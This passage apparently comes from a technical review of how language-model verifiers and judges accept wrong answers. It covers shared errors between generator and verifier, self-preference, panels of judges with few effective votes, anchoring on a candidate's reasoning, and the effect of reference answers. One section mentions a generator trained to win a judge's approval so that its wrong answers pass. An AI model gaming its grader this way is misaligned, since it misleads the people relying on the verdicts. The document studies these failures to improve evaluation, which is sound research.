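If the verifier and generator choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong (s = 0.6), a verifier that solves 70% of four-option questions accepts 18% of wrong candidates. It would accept 10% if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Its verdicts become worse than chance when it solves fewer than 37.5% of questions, compared with 25% if its errors were evenly spread.

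Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but the company's name is a poor predictor of this agreement. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture and size. Strong models' remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong option. Faulty answer keys could also raise the measured overlap, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Stronger verifiers can still accept fewer wrong candidates overall. A verifier with p = 0.7 and s = 0.5 accepts 15% of wrong candidates, while one with p = 0.9 and s = 0.8 accepts 8%.

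*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Questions that every model gets wrong are also the most likely to have a faulty answer key.

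Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, which is an automated form of solve-and-match. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones. The table shows how this happens with a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly. The 60% rate at which models agree when both are wrong is the HELM average, and the other inputs are invented.

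| Share of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 78% |
| Only the graded model right | 4% | 12% |
| Only the judge right | 24% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 65.6% | 82.8% |

The weaker model gains more from shared errors than it loses on questions that only it got right, while the stronger model loses more than it gains. As a result, a true gap of 30 points between them shrinks to about 17.

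### Verifier gain

A false acceptance matters most when the verifier decides which answer to keep. In rejection sampling, the generator keeps producing solutions to a problem until the verifier accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* introduces a measure of how much this helps, called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − generator accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the generator's accuracy is a, then

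precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

where FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones. Precision is 54/66, or 82%, so the gain is 22 points. If the verifier shared more of the generator's mistakes and accepted 60% of the wrong solutions, precision would be 54/78, or 69%, and the gain would drop to 9 points.

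Unlike plain accuracy, gain gives no credit to a verifier that accepts everything.

The paper presents precision as the accuracy that rejection sampling approaches with unlimited attempts. This is exactly true for a single problem but can be false for a whole benchmark. The verifier described earlier, which accepted every answer to an easy problem and rejected every answer to a hard one, has a precision of 90% over both problems, while the generator's accuracy is 50%. The calculated gain is 40 points, but the verifier can't improve the answer to either problem.

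The researchers ran rejection sampling for 144 pairs of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, and pairs with a higher calculated gain tended to improve more. This correlation supports comparisons between pairs better than it supports the calculated size of any one gain.

A verifier and a generator share the most errors when they are the same model. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. If it verifies by solve-and-match, it accepts 60% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones, so its precision is 69%, 9 points higher than if it accepted every solution. On a problem where it gives the correct answer in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, verification lowers precision from 40% to 31%.

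Precision on the second problem improves if the wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of the answers are right and three different wrong answers make up 20% each, precision is 57%, a gain of 17 points. A model that gives the same answer on every attempt gains nothing, because it accepts everything it writes.

### Self-verification, relatives and strangers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines. All 37 solved the problems, and the main verification tests used the 21 that had training beyond the base model. The nine benchmarks were:

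- **Mathematics:** GSM8K and AIME.
- **Generated puzzles and calculations:** 3SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication.
- **Knowledge:** GPQA, CommonsenseQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU.

Each verifier judged its own solutions, solutions from other models in its family, and solutions from models in other families. Gains were smallest when verifiers judged their own solutions, slightly larger within the same family, and largest across families. Verifiers that were better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families, and they were no better at improving their own answers.

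Under solve-and-match, a strong model can have a high false positive rate when it verifies its own answers, even though it has fewer wrong answers for a candidate to match. The rate counts only wrong candidates, which come from the problems the model still fails. If it fails those problems the same way each time, it will accept nearly all of its remaining mistakes.

The researchers suggest another reason for the small gains. Strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check has less to find. The researchers searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The phrases don't show whether the checks caught any errors. Both explanations could be right, since a model that has already corrected its unstable errors is left with the consistent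 ones.

A comparison of models before and after reasoning training fits either account. The training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also made models accept more of their own wrong solutions. Their gain from self-verification fell, while their gain from verifying other families' solutions rose.

Part of this pattern may come from which solutions the verifiers judged. A strong model's own solutions are mostly right, which leaves verification little room to improve them. When it verifies other families, many of the solutions come from much weaker models. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to detect, so a strong model also faces harder mistakes when it verifies itself. Averaged over all verifiers, the self- and cross-family tests involve much the same generators, so this objection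 applies mainly to the trend with verifier strength. A fairer test of that trend would give one fixed set of wrong solutions to equally able verifiers from the generator's family and from other families.

The study also counts its DeepSeek models as a separate family from Qwen2.5, although they are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. This labeling probably makes the advantage of unrelated verifiers look smaller than it is.

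### Which tasks gained most

The tasks on which verifiers did well relative to solvers (AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku) also had the highest gains in all three settings. The researchers conclude that such tasks are inherently easier to verify.

The number of possible wrong answers could also explain much of the difference. The four tasks with high gains all have open-ended answers, so two models rarely make the same mistake by accident. Four of the other five are multiple-choice, where a wrong verifier has only three or four wrong options. The fifth, matrix multiplication, is an exception because it has a vast number of possible wrong answers but low gains. Asking the GPQA and MMLU questions without their options would help separate the two explanations.

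Verification by other models, whether from the same family or a different one, helped more on problems that models solved more often. Self-verification showed essentially no such relationship.

### Judging two solutions of one's own

Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, using the same method as for the 350 GPT-4o pairs described earlier, which let them test each model on pairs of its own solutions.

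| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's score fell by 19.5 points on its own pairs. GPT-4o did slightly better on its own pairs than on Claude's, but the 2.7-point difference is within the noise for sets of this size.

The two sets have different mixes of subjects, but this explains very little of the drop in Claude's score. If Claude had scored the same in each subject as it did on GPT-4o's pairs, the new mix would have lowered its total only to 63.8%.

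The choice of questions matters more. Each set contains only questions that its generator sometimes got wrong, so Claude's pairs come from questions that Claude finds hard, while GPT-4o's pairs include many that Claude can answer reliably. The wrong response in each of Claude's pairs is also a mistake that Claude is known to make. For both reasons, solve-and-match predicts that Claude will score lower on its own pairs, even if it has no bias in how it reads its own work.

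The scoring adds to this disadvantage, because a judge has to pick the correct response in both orders, and its own set consists of the questions on which its answers vary. If a judge solves the question afresh each time, is right 60% of the time, and otherwise reaches the wrong answer in the pair, it succeeds in both orders only 36% of the time.

GPT-4o's scores don't rule out the same disadvantage. Tan and colleagues think Claude's pairs are harder in general, because Claude is the stronger model. If so, both judges would score lower on Claude's pairs than on GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o would no longer be judging its own mistakes, which could offset part of its drop. If the extra difficulty is the same for both judges, the two judges' disadvantages add up to 19.5 − 2.7, or about 17 points. The four scores aren't enough to work out how much of that total belongs to each judge.

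### Preferring one's own answer for good and bad reasons

A judge often compares its own answer with another model's. Choosing its own is reasonable if that answer is right. To separate this case from the one where the judge prefers its own wrong answer, Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

On MATH500 problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to another model's, its answer was the correct one 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it preferred its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, the figure was 73%. Random guessing would give 25%.

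The 97% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and wrong in 5, and that it prefers its own answer in all 95 of the pairs where it is right and 4 of the 5 where it is wrong. Its answer is then correct in 95 of the 99 pairs where it preferred it, or 96%. But it failed to recognise its own mistake in 4 out of 5 cases, which an average over all 100 pairs would barely reflect.

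Models that solved more problems were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that a strong model makes its few remaining mistakes consistently, as in self-verification.

Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict preferred their own wrong answers less often, and models trained to reason at length did this least often. The reduction was larger for mathematics and code than for MMLU. Reasoning gives a judge a chance to reach a different answer or find the faulty step, but it helps less if the judge repeats the mistake.

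The study measures how a judge treats its own mistakes when the other answer is correct. It leaves out pairs in which both answers are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a judge accepts another model's solution because both made the same mistake.

### Shared answers and shared style

A judge may prefer its own wrong solution because it agrees with the answer or because the wording is familiar. Either cause could also explain the main evidence in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models similar to the generator make worse verifiers.

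For that test, the researchers used the three smallest post-trained models in each of four families. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and measured the average similarity between the embeddings of two models' solutions. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. In pairs from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Gains within the same family were too small to show a clear trend.

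An embedding of a whole solution reflects its vocabulary, length and layout, and changing the final answer from 3 to 0 barely alters it. The embedding model in the study also cuts off everything after the first 384 tokens by default, so the final answer in a long solution may not have affected the embedding. The measure therefore reflects shared style more than shared mistakes, although models with similar training probably share both.

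The researchers repeated the analysis, measuring similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text. Again, as similarity increased, false acceptances rose and cross-family gain fell. Same-family gain rose very slightly. Like the earlier measure, this one combines similarity in wording with similarity in answers.

To separate style from answer, a researcher could have one model rewrite another's wrong solutions in its own style without changing the steps or the answer. The verifier would then judge four kinds of wrong candidate:

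| Wrong candidate | Solve-and-match | Preference for familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's wrong answer, familiar style | accepts | accepts more often |
| Verifier's wrong answer, unfamiliar style | accepts | accepts less often |
| Different wrong answer, familiar style | rejects | accepts more often |
| Different wrong answer, unfamiliar style | rejects | accepts less often |

The JudgeBench test already covers a small part of this. Both responses in Claude's pairs have Claude's style, so a preference for that style can't explain why Claude picks the wrong one.

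Whether an error is in the model's own output may also matter. Han cites a 2025 experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to catch an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output, although they caught the same errors when someone else supplied them. Inability to solve the problem would affect both cases, so it can't fully explain the difference. A verifier may therefore accept its own mistakes more often than shared wrong answers alone would predict.

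### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several verifiers is a common way to correct one verifier's mistakes, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of nine verifiers accepts 30% of wrong candidates. If their errors were independent, a majority would accept only about 10%. If all nine accept the same 30%, the majority also accepts 30%, no better than a single verifier.

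In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where a real panel lies between these extremes. The nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

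Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best member.

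All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in the whole set.

The figure of two votes doesn't transfer directly to checking mathematics, because the judges classified sentences instead of grading solutions and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On such items, models may agree on a defensible minority reading. However, people had 5.8 effective votes on the same data, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the models' low figure. Kohli also tested the judges on pairs of model responses from RewardBench, which is closer to ordinary grading, and found 2.0 effective votes.

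A panel can be worse than its best member on questions with definite answers too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct minority was often outvoted.

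Weighting the votes differently helps only a little. Kohli's best alternative closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. But *Checking the Checkers* cites another study in which a method that models the correlation between judges did help. A simple vote can still be useful to someone without the labelled data needed to identify the best judge.

Requiring every verifier to accept a candidate doesn't remove shared errors either. Han shows that if half the candidates are correct and the verifiers never catch 10% of the wrong ones, at most 91% of the accepted candidates will be correct, however many checks there are. That calculation assumes verifiers accept every correct candidate. Solve-and-match verifiers reject correct candidates on problems they can't solve, so each added check may discard more of them. In one of Han's theoretical examples,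 each check accepts an average of 67% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. The first checks raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct, but further checks eventually lower it, because the wrong candidates that remain are the ones the verifier nearly always accepts.

A panel's designer can estimate how often prospective judges will make the same mistakes by first testing them on problems with known answers. When all the available models agree on wrong answers, Han recommends changing the source of evidence, for example by adding a check that runs code or uses another external tool.

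## Verdicts that do not follow the verifier's own answer

Shared errors can explain some false acceptances, but probably not as many as Zhou and colleagues measured in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those that Qwen3-32B wrote. Open-ended problems have many possible wrong answers, so a verifier that solves them independently should rarely reach the same wrong answer as the solution it is checking, and should therefore reject most wrong solutions.

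### Stronger generators and fewer rejections

The two figures cover only problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. Each generator contributed one wrong solution per problem, so all the generators are compared on the same problems. In all three domains, nearly all verifiers rejected wrong solutions less often when they came from stronger generators. The same was true of Qwen3-235B, the two reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-72B when the prompt told it to solve the problem first.

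Under pure solve-and-match, a TNR of 0.17 means that Qwen2.5-72B reached the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on 83% of the problems Qwen3-32B got wrong. It could then have solved at most 17% of those problems, and even if it solved none, 83% of its wrong answers would have to match Qwen3-32B's. On four-option questions, where two models can easily coincide, Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers matched an average of 60% of the time when both models were wrong. At that rate, a verifier that solved none of the problems would still reject 40% of the wrong solutions.

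The verifier's solving rate is the same for both generators because the problems are the same. The whole difference would therefore have to come from how often the verifier makes the same errors as each generator. Qwen2.5-72B would have to share 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Some difference is plausible, since related models and stronger models share more errors. Sharing 83% would leave a solving rate of at most 17%, which is possible because the selection leaves out the easiest problems. But Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of the problems that the 15 models solved in 20 to 30% of attempts, so the selected problems would have to be harder than those.

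Faulty labels could make the verifier look worse than it was. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct. If the same share of Qwen3-32B's supposedly wrong answers were mislabelled and the verifier accepted all of those, its true TNR would be 0.20 instead of 0.17. For the true TNR to reach 0.68, 75% of them would have to be mislabelled.

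Verdicts on correct solutions provide a cleaner test, because shared errors don't affect them. All correct solutions to a problem have the same final answer, so a verifier that only compares answers should accept them equally often, whichever model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues gave every generator the same problems and found that verifiers accepted a larger share of the correct solutions from stronger generators. The increase was mild, and most acceptance rates were already above 0.7, but it shows that something other than the final answer affected the verdicts. It may have been the quality of the steps, since weak models probably reach right answers through bad reasoning more often than strong ones.

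### Surface errors in wrong solutions

Zhou and colleagues propose that weak generators make visible mistakes, while strong ones make an early error and then reason consistently from it. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for three kinds of surface error in 98,782 wrong responses:

- **Self-contradiction:** the response makes claims that cannot all be true.
- **Basic mistakes:** it gets simple arithmetic or an elementary fact wrong.
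- **Incompleteness:** it never gives a final answer.

The share of wrong responses with such errors fell as generators got stronger. This fits a verifier that inspects the steps and catches only obvious faults, but the fall would have to be large to explain the two rejection rates for Qwen2.5-72B. If a verifier rejected 90% of wrong solutions with a surface error and 10% of the rest, about 73% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions would need a surface error, compared with about 9% of Qwen3-32B's.

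The analysis shows that surface errors and rejections both become rarer with stronger generators, which would also happen if neither caused the other. It doesn't link surface errors to individual verdicts. Comparing solutions by the same generator with and without a surface error would be more convincing.

Solve-and-match predicts part of the same trend. A response without a final answer has nothing to match, so the verifier should reject it. Careless arithmetic produces varied wrong answers, which are less likely to match the verifier's own wrong answer. Self-contradictions are the most informative of the three categories, because a self-contradictory solution can still end in the verifier's answer.

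### One problem and two verdicts

In one of the study's examples, the same verifier judges two wrong solutions to one problem. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2, which happens in 1 of 36 cases, or if both pick odd primes, which happens in 25, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

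Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly but also added the cases with an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B found the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both pick 2 and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, could solve the problem but didn't apply that ability to GPT-4o's solution. The example doesn't quite establish this, because Llama-3.1-8B had already written down both favourable cases and their probabilities. Qwen2.5-72B only had to leave out the third number and add the other two, so it may never have found the missing case by itself. In both verdicts, it seems to have started from the candidate's list of cases.

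That leaves two explanations for the false acceptance. Qwen2.5-72B may have solved the problem again and reached 25/36 because it followed GPT-4o's reasoning. Or it may have checked each line, found no arithmetic errors, and missed the omission without reaching any answer of its own.

### Accepting by default

A verifier could also accept any solution it has no reason to reject. The prompt in Zhou and colleagues' study asks the verifier to identify mistakes, so a verifier that finds none will presumably answer "correct".

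Other work provides some evidence of a leaning toward acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites tests in which the entire response was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Qwen2.5-72B accepted such responses 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These responses contain no answer, so no comparison of answers could justify accepting them. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, leaned the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

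A fixed tendency to accept can't alone explain why the same verifier's verdicts differ so much between two generators. The verifier must also inspect the solutions and accept them unless it detects a fault, and stronger generators produce fewer detectable faults.

### Verifiers that can solve the problem

The clearest cases against solve-and-match are wrong verdicts on problems the verifier can solve. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper on MT-Bench, for example, GPT-4 wrongly graded an elementary mathematics question that it could solve alone. A single example can't show how often this happens.

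In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Chenyu Zhou, who was not involved in *Variation in Verification*, measured this for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model first answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and only 21% of its answers were correct. It then judged those answers in two ways. In one, it saw each answer and assessed it. In the other, it solved the problem again without seeing the earlier answer, which passed only if it matched the new one.

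| Procedure | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the answer | 96% | 65% |
| Judge solves without seeing it | 97% | 1.2% |

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so under solve-and-match it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, but it accepted 65%. The 7% limit assumes that the questions with wrong candidates are no harder than the others, and they could be. But they make up 79% of all questions, so even if all of the judge's failures fell among them, the limit would rise only to about 9%.

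Other judges made the same kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and two larger Qwen3 models accepted between 48% and 76% of the same wrong answers.

Part of the gap may come from how much the judge could write. In a second experiment, with answers from Gemma-3-12B, the judge that saw the answer could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. If the main comparison had a similar imbalance, it partly measured the benefit of longer reasoning.

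### Whether the verifier's answer changes

Zhou calls the cause anchoring, meaning that the verifier's verdict depends on the candidate instead of on an independent solution. In one version, the verifier's own solution becomes more like the candidate. Zhou calculates how much information about the candidate would have to leak into the verifier's solution to account for the false acceptances. This calculation assumes that the verifier produced a solution and compared it with the candidate.

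Another of the paper's tests suggests that the judge often didn't base its verdict on its own answer. The test used 128 questions, with wrong answers from a version of the generator that training had made better at winning the judge's approval. When told to recompute the problem and reject if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, although it could see the proposed answer in both cases.

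When the judge could see the candidate, 97% of the answers it wrote down were correct, so seeing a wrong answer did not usually change its solution. A better explanation is that the judge did not solve the problem, or worked on it too briefly, unless the prompt made it state an answer. These were grade-school problems, which are easy for Qwen3-4B. A persuasive argument might have more influence on a problem the model only partly understands.

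Hiding the candidate answer helps little if the model makes the same mistake without seeing it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. When a model solved a question again without seeing the original wrong answer, its new answer was compatible with that error 79.0% of the time. This suggests that the model repeated the error on its own rather than being influenced by the candidate. But some of the repeats would be coincidence if many of the questions have only a few plausible answers.

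In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, a stronger judge from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, seemed to be persuaded by faulty programs, but it may have shared their error. The programs were supposed to merge overlapping intervals. In two runs, the judge accepted 90 and 93 of 96 programs that also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). When explaining its score for one of them, it quoted the faulty line, correctly described what the line did, and gave this as a reason for full marks.

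The judge had misread the task, not overlooked something in the code, and its own attempts contained variants of the same misreading. The 90 and 93 acceptances are not independent, because each batch of programs built on the highest-scoring earlier ones. But the case shows why a researcher needs the verifier's own answer before concluding that a candidate misled it.

### What happens inside small models

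Researchers can also look for the verifier's answer in its internal calculations. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this for four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematics version, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. The models read short word problems, each with a solution, in which two single-digit numbers add up to a two-digit number. They then predicted, without giving any reasoning, whether the solution was valid.

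A solution such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" contains the sum twice. The researchers put an error into the equation, the final sentence, or both, and paired each resulting prompt with the same prompt without the error. When the two numbers differed, the models could usually detect the error, although Qwen2.5-1.5B classified only about 60% of pairs correctly. When both were the same wrong number, such as 16, all four models did badly, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to 12%. Yet every model always predicted the right sum when it had to complete the equation.

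The researchers looked for the parts of each model responsible for its verdicts, starting from a technique called activation patching. The model processes two prompts, one with an error and one without. A researcher then copies one component's internal values from the run with the error into the run without it. If the output moves towards "invalid", that component affects the verdict. Testing every component this way is slow, so the researchers used a faster approximation. They found that fewer than 0.1% of the connections in each model were enough to reproduce its verdicts.

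These components included attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits in the equation matched those in the final sentence, whether or not the sum was right. The researchers took a prompt with 16 in both the equation and the final sentence and replaced the values of six consistency heads with values from a prompt in which only the equation was wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B then detected many more of the errors. As a control, the researchers replaced the values of six other heads.

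The correct sum appeared only after the model had checked for matching digits, too late for the check to use it. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the sum from the model's internal values, and it succeeded only in the higher layers, after the check had taken place. In a second intervention, they took the values from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum, where the model is working out what the second digit should be, and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. This improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81%, presumably in percentage points.

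This is the most direct evidence that a model can compute an answer and still not use it in a verdict. It also fits Gorbett and Jana's finding that, on GSM8K, asking small verifiers directly whether an answer was correct was far less informative than measuring the probability they assigned to it. The verifiers evidently had some information about the right answer, but it had little influence on their verdicts.

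The mechanism may not apply to verifiers that write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the sum is part of the text, so even the lowest layers can use it when processing the next words. This could be one reason writing down an answer first made such a difference for Qwen3-4B. The study also covers only single-digit addition and models far smaller than current ones, and the approximation it used may miss some relevant components.

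### An experiment to separate the explanations

The primes problem can serve as a model for a better test. A researcher would choose problems that the verifier reliably solves alone, and vary the candidate's reasoning and final answer independently. The reasoning either includes the case where both pick 2 or omits it, and the final answer is either 13/18 or 25/36. The explanations predict these verdicts:

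| Reasoning and final answer | Independent solve-and-match | Candidate changes the verifier's solution | Inspection that misses the omission | Always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 13/18 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Complete, 25/36 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Omits a case, 25/36 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Omits a case, 13/18 | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |

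In the last row, a verifier that follows the incomplete reasoning arrives at 25/36, which doesn't match the stated 13/18. A verifier that inspects the steps rejects the same solution because its last line doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

The third and fourth columns are identical, so verdicts alone can't distinguish a changed solution from a missed omission. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to record the verifier's answer before and after it reads the candidate. If the verifier answers 13/18 alone but 25/36 after reading the incomplete solution, the candidate has changed the verifier's solution. If it still answers 13/18 but accepts the candidate, the verdict doesn't depend on that answer.

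No published study seems to have done all of this. Zhou recorded the judge's answers with and without the candidate in view, but did not vary the reasoning and the final answer separately. Bertolazzi and colleagues varied them separately, using solutions of two short sentences. Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly passed solutions with the same wrong number in the equation and the final answer, and was better at catching a wrong equation followed by the correct final answer. Solve-and-match predicts the reverse, if it compares only the final number. The pattern fits the column for inspection, if the inspection is very shallow and checks only whether the two numbers agree.

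Asking the verifier for an answer can change how it judges, as it did for Qwen3-4B, which complicates the before-and-after measurement. The researcher should therefore use three separate runs to collect the answer given alone, the answer given with the candidate in view, and the verdict. Even then, an unchanged answer in the second run doesn't prove that the verifier worked out that answer while giving its verdict in the third. With an open model, a probe like the one in *The Validation Gap* could test whether the right answer is present internally just before the verdict. Adding or removing that information would show whether the verdict depends on it.

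## What a reference answer in the prompt changes

A verifier with a reference answer in its prompt no longer needs an answer of its own, because it can compare the candidate with the reference. If it does only that, the solve-and-match formula still applies, with the reference in place of the verifier's own answer. Let r be the chance that the reference is right, and q the chance that a given wrong candidate has the same final answer as the reference. Then

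balanced accuracy = (1 + r − q) / 2

With a reference answer in the prompt, the formula no longer depends on the verifier's solving rate. If the reference is correct, r is 1 and q is 0, so even a verifier that can't solve the problem makes no mistakes. A verifier given a wrong reference rejects every correct candidate.

*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark with known answers, assumes that a correct reference helps a judge. GPT-4 Turbo made far too many errors when it graded competition mathematics and logic puzzles without a reference, but the paper adds that a judge with the true answer could "of course" grade them. Later experiments mostly support this, although in some of them the verifier's own answer still affects the verdict when a reference is present.

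### GPT-4's references in MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues tried reference answers in 2023 because GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics. They had GPT-4 compare two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, on their answers to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if it called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times with a reasoning prompt that told it to answer the question before grading, and 3 times with the reference-guided prompt.

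GPT-4 had written those references itself in a separate call, so they contained nothing it couldn't work out alone. The gain over the default prompt came from making GPT-4 solve each problem and compare answers, which is solve-and-match. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 often repeated the same mistake as the answers it was grading. Because it wrote the references before seeing those answers, it couldn't copy a mistake from them. The reasoning and reference prompts differed by only three failures over ten questions, which is too small a difference to show how much this mattered.

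The test also couldn't show the harm a wrong reference does. It counted only the wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, but a wrong reference mainly makes a judge reject correct answers.

Krumdick and colleagues corrected 15 of GPT-4's 40 references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Each of the 15 was either wrong or inconsistent (it had the right final answer but invalid reasoning). The triangle with area 0 was one of the wrong ones.

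That leaves 25 sound references, or 62.5%. Human graders passed 75% of GPT-4o's own responses to these questions and 85% of Llama 3.3 70B's. The comparison is rough, because an inconsistent reference still has a usable final answer. But if these newer models graded only by comparing responses with a reference, they might well do better with their own answers than with GPT-4's, so a reference written by an older model can make a stronger judge less accurate.

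### Five kinds of reference

Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges the same questions and responses with five kinds of reference:

- **None:** the judge sees only the question and the response.
- **Own:** the judge's own response to the question, which nobody has checked.
- **Human:** a correct answer that a person wrote or corrected, with its reasoning.
- **Wrong:** a human reference that a person has edited to reach a different answer in the same style.
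- **Random:** a reference for some other question.

Giving a judge its own answer as the reference makes it grade by solve-and-match. The judge has already solved the problem, and the prompt presents its answer as correct even if it is wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, in pairwise grading.

| Judge | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Unsolved: none | Unsolved: own | Unsolved: human |
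|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

These figures, like the earlier no-reference results, come from the paper's 2025 version. The pattern is the same in the April 2026 revision, where GPT-4o's kappa with its own reference is 0.86 on solved questions and 0.16 on unsolved ones.

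Giving each of the five judges its own answer as a reference raised agreement on the questions it had solved and lowered agreement on the questions it had not. Solve-and-match predicts both changes, though the individual decreases are small compared with their margins of error. This also implies that the judges were not fully using solve-and-match without a reference, because if they had been, adding their own answers to the prompt would have changed little. Lin and colleagues similarly found that solving and judging correlated more strongly once each judge's own answer was in the prompt.

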